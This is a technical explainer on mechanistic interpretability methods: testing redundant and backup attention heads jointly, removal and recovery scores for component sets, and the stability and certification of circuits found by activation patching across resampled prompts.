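Random sets rarely contain a particular redundant group. With $p = 0.01$, a given pair of components appears together in one run in 10,000 on average, so 4,000 runs will probably never patch both at once. Two components that can replace each other can therefore both pass the test.

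*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a stricter test that covers joint changes. It checks whether the output could move beyond a chosen tolerance when the activations of all components outside a circuit are replaced with any that inputs within a set distance of the original could produce. If it could not, the circuit has a guarantee for that whole range of inputs, whereas the Welch test gives a statistical bound for the sampled prompt pairs.

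## Testing the verified components together

Verification measures the effect of patching each component alone, so it discards both components in a pair where either can compensate for the other. Discarding them is correct under that definition of an effect.

The table extends the earlier example of A and B, here two heads, with the result of patching both together. A score of 1 means the behaviour is intact, and 0 means it is lost. "Restore" refers to denoising.

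| | Noise A | Noise B | Noise both | Restore A | Restore B | Restore both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Both heads are needed | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

If either head is enough on its own, the effects of noising each head separately add up to 0, although the pair is responsible for the whole behaviour. If both heads are needed, the effects add up to −2, twice the real loss.

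Testing every pair is rarely practical. The 720 candidate heads in the running example form 258,840 pairs, and the 184,320 neurons form 17 billion. Searching in the denoising direction as well takes much less compute, because the screen already runs both prompts and the second ranking needs only one more backward pass.

### Backup heads

Nanda calls the first row of the table parallel redundancy, because both heads do the same work at the same time. In serial redundancy, a later head does nothing relevant until an earlier one fails, and then takes over. Denoising won't find this backup head because it does nothing relevant on the clean prompt, so its clean activation contains nothing useful to restore.

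The backup heads of GPT-2 Small are an example. Setting the output of head 9 in layer 9 to zero removes one of the model's main Name Mover Heads. Nanda reports that a backup head in a later layer then adds more to the right name's logit. A "negative" head, which normally lowers that logit, also lowers it less. Both changes hide part of the damage. The amount of compensation can depend on how the researcher removes the head, since an activation from another prompt may be close enough to normal that no backup head responds.

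One possible cause of this self-repair is dropout, a training method that randomly sets some attention weights to zero and so penalizes a model for relying on a single head. Dropout can't be the only cause, because McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of self-repair, which they named the hydra effect, in a model trained without it.

Self-repair can also distort the ranking. If backups make up for 70 percent of a loss, a head that contributes 1 logit ranks below a head that contributes 0.4 and has no backup.

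A researcher can look for backups by screening again with the main heads patched. This takes one forward and one backward pass per prompt pair, because the noise activations are already stored. Patching the main heads activates the backups, so their estimates should be larger in magnitude than in the first screen. For example, if A and B are redundant, noising B changes the estimate for A from 0 to −1.

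### When the estimate and the exact effect disagree

The first screen sometimes flags a backup head even without this extra step. Nanda observed in GPT-2 Small that attribution patching can give a large estimate for such a head when exact patching gives almost zero. For example, suppose that moving the head a fraction $t$ of the way to its noise activation changes the metric by $-2t(1-t)$. The slope at the start is −2, so attribution patching estimates an effect of −2. But the metric falls by 0.5 at the halfway point and then recovers fully, so the exact effect of the full patch is 0.

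The more useful number depends on the question. If the question is which components the model needs on this prompt, the answer is 0, and the estimate is a false positive. Someone who wants to switch the behaviour off needs to know about the backup, because the behaviour may survive without the main heads. For that purpose, the estimate is only a hint. Nanda warns that it may have the wrong sign, and it doesn't measure how much the backup could contribute.

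A separate list of components with large estimates but small measured effects is therefore useful. Verification produces this list without extra computation, and the researcher can add the listed components to the shortlist in a joint test. However, the list will miss redundant components whose estimates are also zero, like A and B.

### Patching the shortlist as a set

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, which usually tests components one at a time, from confirmatory patching, which tests many at once to check a proposed circuit. A confirmatory test of a shortlist can follow these steps:

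1. Fix the set of components and collect prompt pairs that played no part in choosing them.
2. Run each clean prompt with noise activations for the whole set, and record how much of the behaviour disappears. This is *removal*.
3. Run each noise prompt with clean activations for the whole set, and record how much of the behaviour returns. This is *recovery*.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with random sets of the same size, drawn from the same layers.
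5. Run each clean prompt with noise activations for everything outside the set, and check whether the behaviour survives.

Testing a set takes one forward pass per prompt pair in each direction, however many components the set contains. One shortlist and 30 random sets on 50 new pairs take 3,100 passes, plus 100 to collect the activations. If the shortlist were just another random set, it would have about a 3 percent chance of beating all 30. Matching the random sets to the shortlist's layers matters because late heads at the last position can often change the output more directly than early ones.

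In the running example, if noising ten heads together lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to −2.1, removal is 80 percent, because the drop of 5.6 covers that share of the 7-logit gap between the prompts. High recovery with low removal suggests that components outside the set can do the same job. High removal with low recovery suggests that the behaviour also needs something outside the set, or that the patch has damaged the model.

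A set that contains only the last stage of a mechanism can also achieve high recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its clean activation already includes the head's contribution. Step 5 reveals that the head is missing from the set, because when the head is noised, the neuron computes its activation from the wrong input and the behaviour fails.

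The prompts for this test should be more varied than those for the search. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend confirmatory prompts that vary everything the proposed circuit is supposed to handle. Otherwise, a set of components can pass the test even if it is missing those that respond the same way to both prompts in a pair.

### A search that scores sets by removal and recovery

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, chose heads by their joint effect from the start. Their prompts contain a long string of the letters B and C, followed by 50 copies of A and a request to choose between the words "various" and "successful". Neither answer is correct. The metric is the difference between the two words' logits, and the effect they studied is the change in this metric when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150 and the number of Cs falls from 150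 to 50.

Their search in Pythia-410M narrows the model's 384 heads in three stages. It keeps the 192 heads whose direct contribution to the metric changes most, then the 48 of those that score best when patched alone. It then builds a set of up to 12 from these, one head at a time, always adding the head that most improves the score of the whole set.

The score combines two measurements at the last position. For removal, the researchers set the heads' outputs to zero and measured how much of the effect disappeared. For recovery, they replaced the outputs with averages from the other count and measured how close the metric came to its value for that count. They tested recovery in both directions. Overshooting lowers a set's score. If the effect is 2 logits, a patch that moves the metric by 1.6 and one that moves it by 2.4 both score 0.8 for recovery.

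The last three columns show the sum of removal and recovery, so a perfect set scores 2. They compare the joint search with two rankings of single heads, each cut off at the same number of heads. One ranks heads by their recovery score from patching in one direction, and the other by their direct contribution to the metric.

| Order of letters | Heads | Removal | Recovery | Removal, random sets | Joint search | Ranked by patching | Ranked by contribution |
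|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B first | 1 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 1.88 | 1.87 | 1.88 |
| C first | 12 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 1.41 | 1.29 | 1.35 |
| Alternating | 3 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.06 | 1.83 | 1.70 | 1.77 |
| Random | about 7 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 1.69 | 1.52 | 1.61 |

The chosen sets perform far better than random sets from the same layers. They also outperform the ranking by patching, by a modest 8 to 11 percent, wherever the set has more than one head. Testing heads together may not account for all of this gain, because the joint search aimed for removal and recovery in both directions, whereas the ranking used recovery in only one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the two causes. The ranking by contribution removed slightly more of the effect than the joint search in every case, but recovered less.

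Interactions between the heads were nevertheless common. In tests of every subset of several eight-head groups, adding a head lowered the combined score in 17 to 31 percent of cases, so a longer shortlist is not always better.

With the heads fixed, the sets also worked on three pairs of counts that the search had not used, where average removal was between 0.61 and 0.84. Changing the order of the letters was a harder test. Heads chosen on random orders had a recovery score of −0.91 when B came first, so patching them moved the metric away from its target. The score was this low partly because it divides by the size of the effect, which was 13 times smaller with B first.

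These results provide little evidence about variation between prompts. Except with random orders, each count has only one possible prompt, so the separate selection and evaluation sets contained copies of the same text.

### Whether other prompts would give the same list

A shortlist can pass a joint test even if some of its components were included because of the choice of prompts. Méloux and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was often about half the mean effect. For the gradient estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

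Suppose a component's effect averages 0.40 logits over 25 prompts and the threshold is 0.35. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the standard error is 0.04, and a new sample of 25 prompts would put the component below the threshold about 11 percent of the time. If the standard deviation equals the mean, this rises to 27 percent. A component averaging 0.80 would almost never fall below the threshold if its standard deviation were half its mean. Exact verification makes a list more stable, but components near the threshold will still enter or leave it when the prompts change.

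Méloux and colleagues then tested whole circuits from EAP-IG, which estimates the effects of edges with integrated gradients. They drew 100 new datasets by resampling the original prompts with replacement and ran the method on each. For each pair of circuits, they measured overlap as the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in at least one of the two. The average overlap across three models was 0.56. At that overlap, two circuits of 100 edges each share about 72 edges. Paraphrasing the prompts gave an average overlap of 0.80, or about 89 shared edges for circuits of the same size, but that average excludes subject–verb agreement, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

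Some of these circuits matched the full model poorly. On indirect object identification, the circuits that seven versions of the method found in an instruction-tuned Llama model had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69 percent of prompts. Their instability is weak evidence that better circuits are also unstable. In small circuits, a change of one edge also greatly reduces the overlap. Two six-edge circuits that share five edges have an overlap of 5/7, or 0.71, which is below the 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest as a minimum for calling a circuit stable.

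The same check takes almost no compute in a two-stage search that stores its results for each prompt, because the researcher can resample the stored estimates and measured effects and rebuild the list without running the model. If a resampled screen selects a component that was never verified, the researcher needs to run the model only to measure that component.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn resampling into a guarantee. Their method makes 1,000 random subsets of the prompts by deleting each prompt with a fixed probability, and finds a circuit from each subset. It includes a component that appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the circuits, excludes one that is absent from more than that share, and makes no decision about the rest. With deletion probability $p$, the guarantee covers up to

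$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or replacements of prompts. For $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.6$, that is one change. Replacing one prompt makes no difference to the 60 percent of subsets that leave it out, so the component's share can fall by at most 40 percentage points, from 95 to 55 percent. It keeps a majority. The theorem as printed claims that the decision itself stays the same, which is too strong, because a component with 55 percent no longer reaches the 95 percent needed for inclusion.

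Protecting against more changes requires smaller subsets. At the same threshold, guaranteeing against 59 changes requires deleting 99 percent of the prompts each time, which is feasible only with a large dataset. The 1,000 runs are manageable. By reusing stored results, Anani and colleagues needed only about 2.4 times the running time of a single search.

With EAP-IG in GPT-2 Small, the certified circuits matched the accuracy of the ordinary ones with fewer edges. They used 13 percent of the model's edges instead of 30 percent on indirect object identification, and 1 percent instead of 4 percent on the greater-than task. The researchers tuned the deletion probability and the threshold for each task and reported the best setting, so a first attempt on a new task may do worse.

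Stable results can still be wrong, however. If saturation pushes an important head to the bottom of the ranking on every prompt, the head will be absent from every circuit, and the method will exclude it with high confidence.

### From a shortlist to a mechanism

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the work of explaining a network into three steps: splitting it into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. Finding the parts that matter for a task only begins the second step. A joint test can support a claim such as "replacing these ten heads removes 80 percent of the behaviour on these prompts, and replacing random heads from the same layers removes 5 percent". The test doesn't show what any of the heads compute.

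In a further experiment, Li and colleagues chose eight heads using only strings of letters, with "yes" and "no" as the possible answers. They then set those heads to zero in a task where the model reads 16 short reports and answers whether more of them support one state than another. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points from 77.2 percent, compared with 0.8 points for random heads from the same layers. The heads clearly affect decisions about ordinary language, but the experiment cannot show whether they weigh the evidence or only help to write "yes" or "no", which both tasks require.

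Sharkey and colleagues recommend treating a description as a hypothesis and testing its predictions. If head 9 in layer 9 copies whichever name it attends to, forcing its attention from "Mary" to "John" should raise the logit of "John". A researcher can also use the proposed mechanism to construct inputs on which the model should fail, as Wang and colleagues did for indirect object identification. Another test is to replace a component with a handwritten version and see whether the model still works.

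Even a correct description may apply only to the prompts in the study. A head that copies names in these sentences could do something unrelated in computer code. Nanda distinguishes this problem from an incomplete description, which leaves out part of what a component does on the text being studied. For example, researchers described induction heads as finding an earlier copy of the current token and predicting the token that followed it, but some also check whether several preceding tokens match.

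A circuit can also fit the average over a set of prompts much better than it fits any one of them. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that performance varies widely between prompts within a single task. To explain a particular answer, the researcher needs to repeat the joint test on the prompt that produced it.
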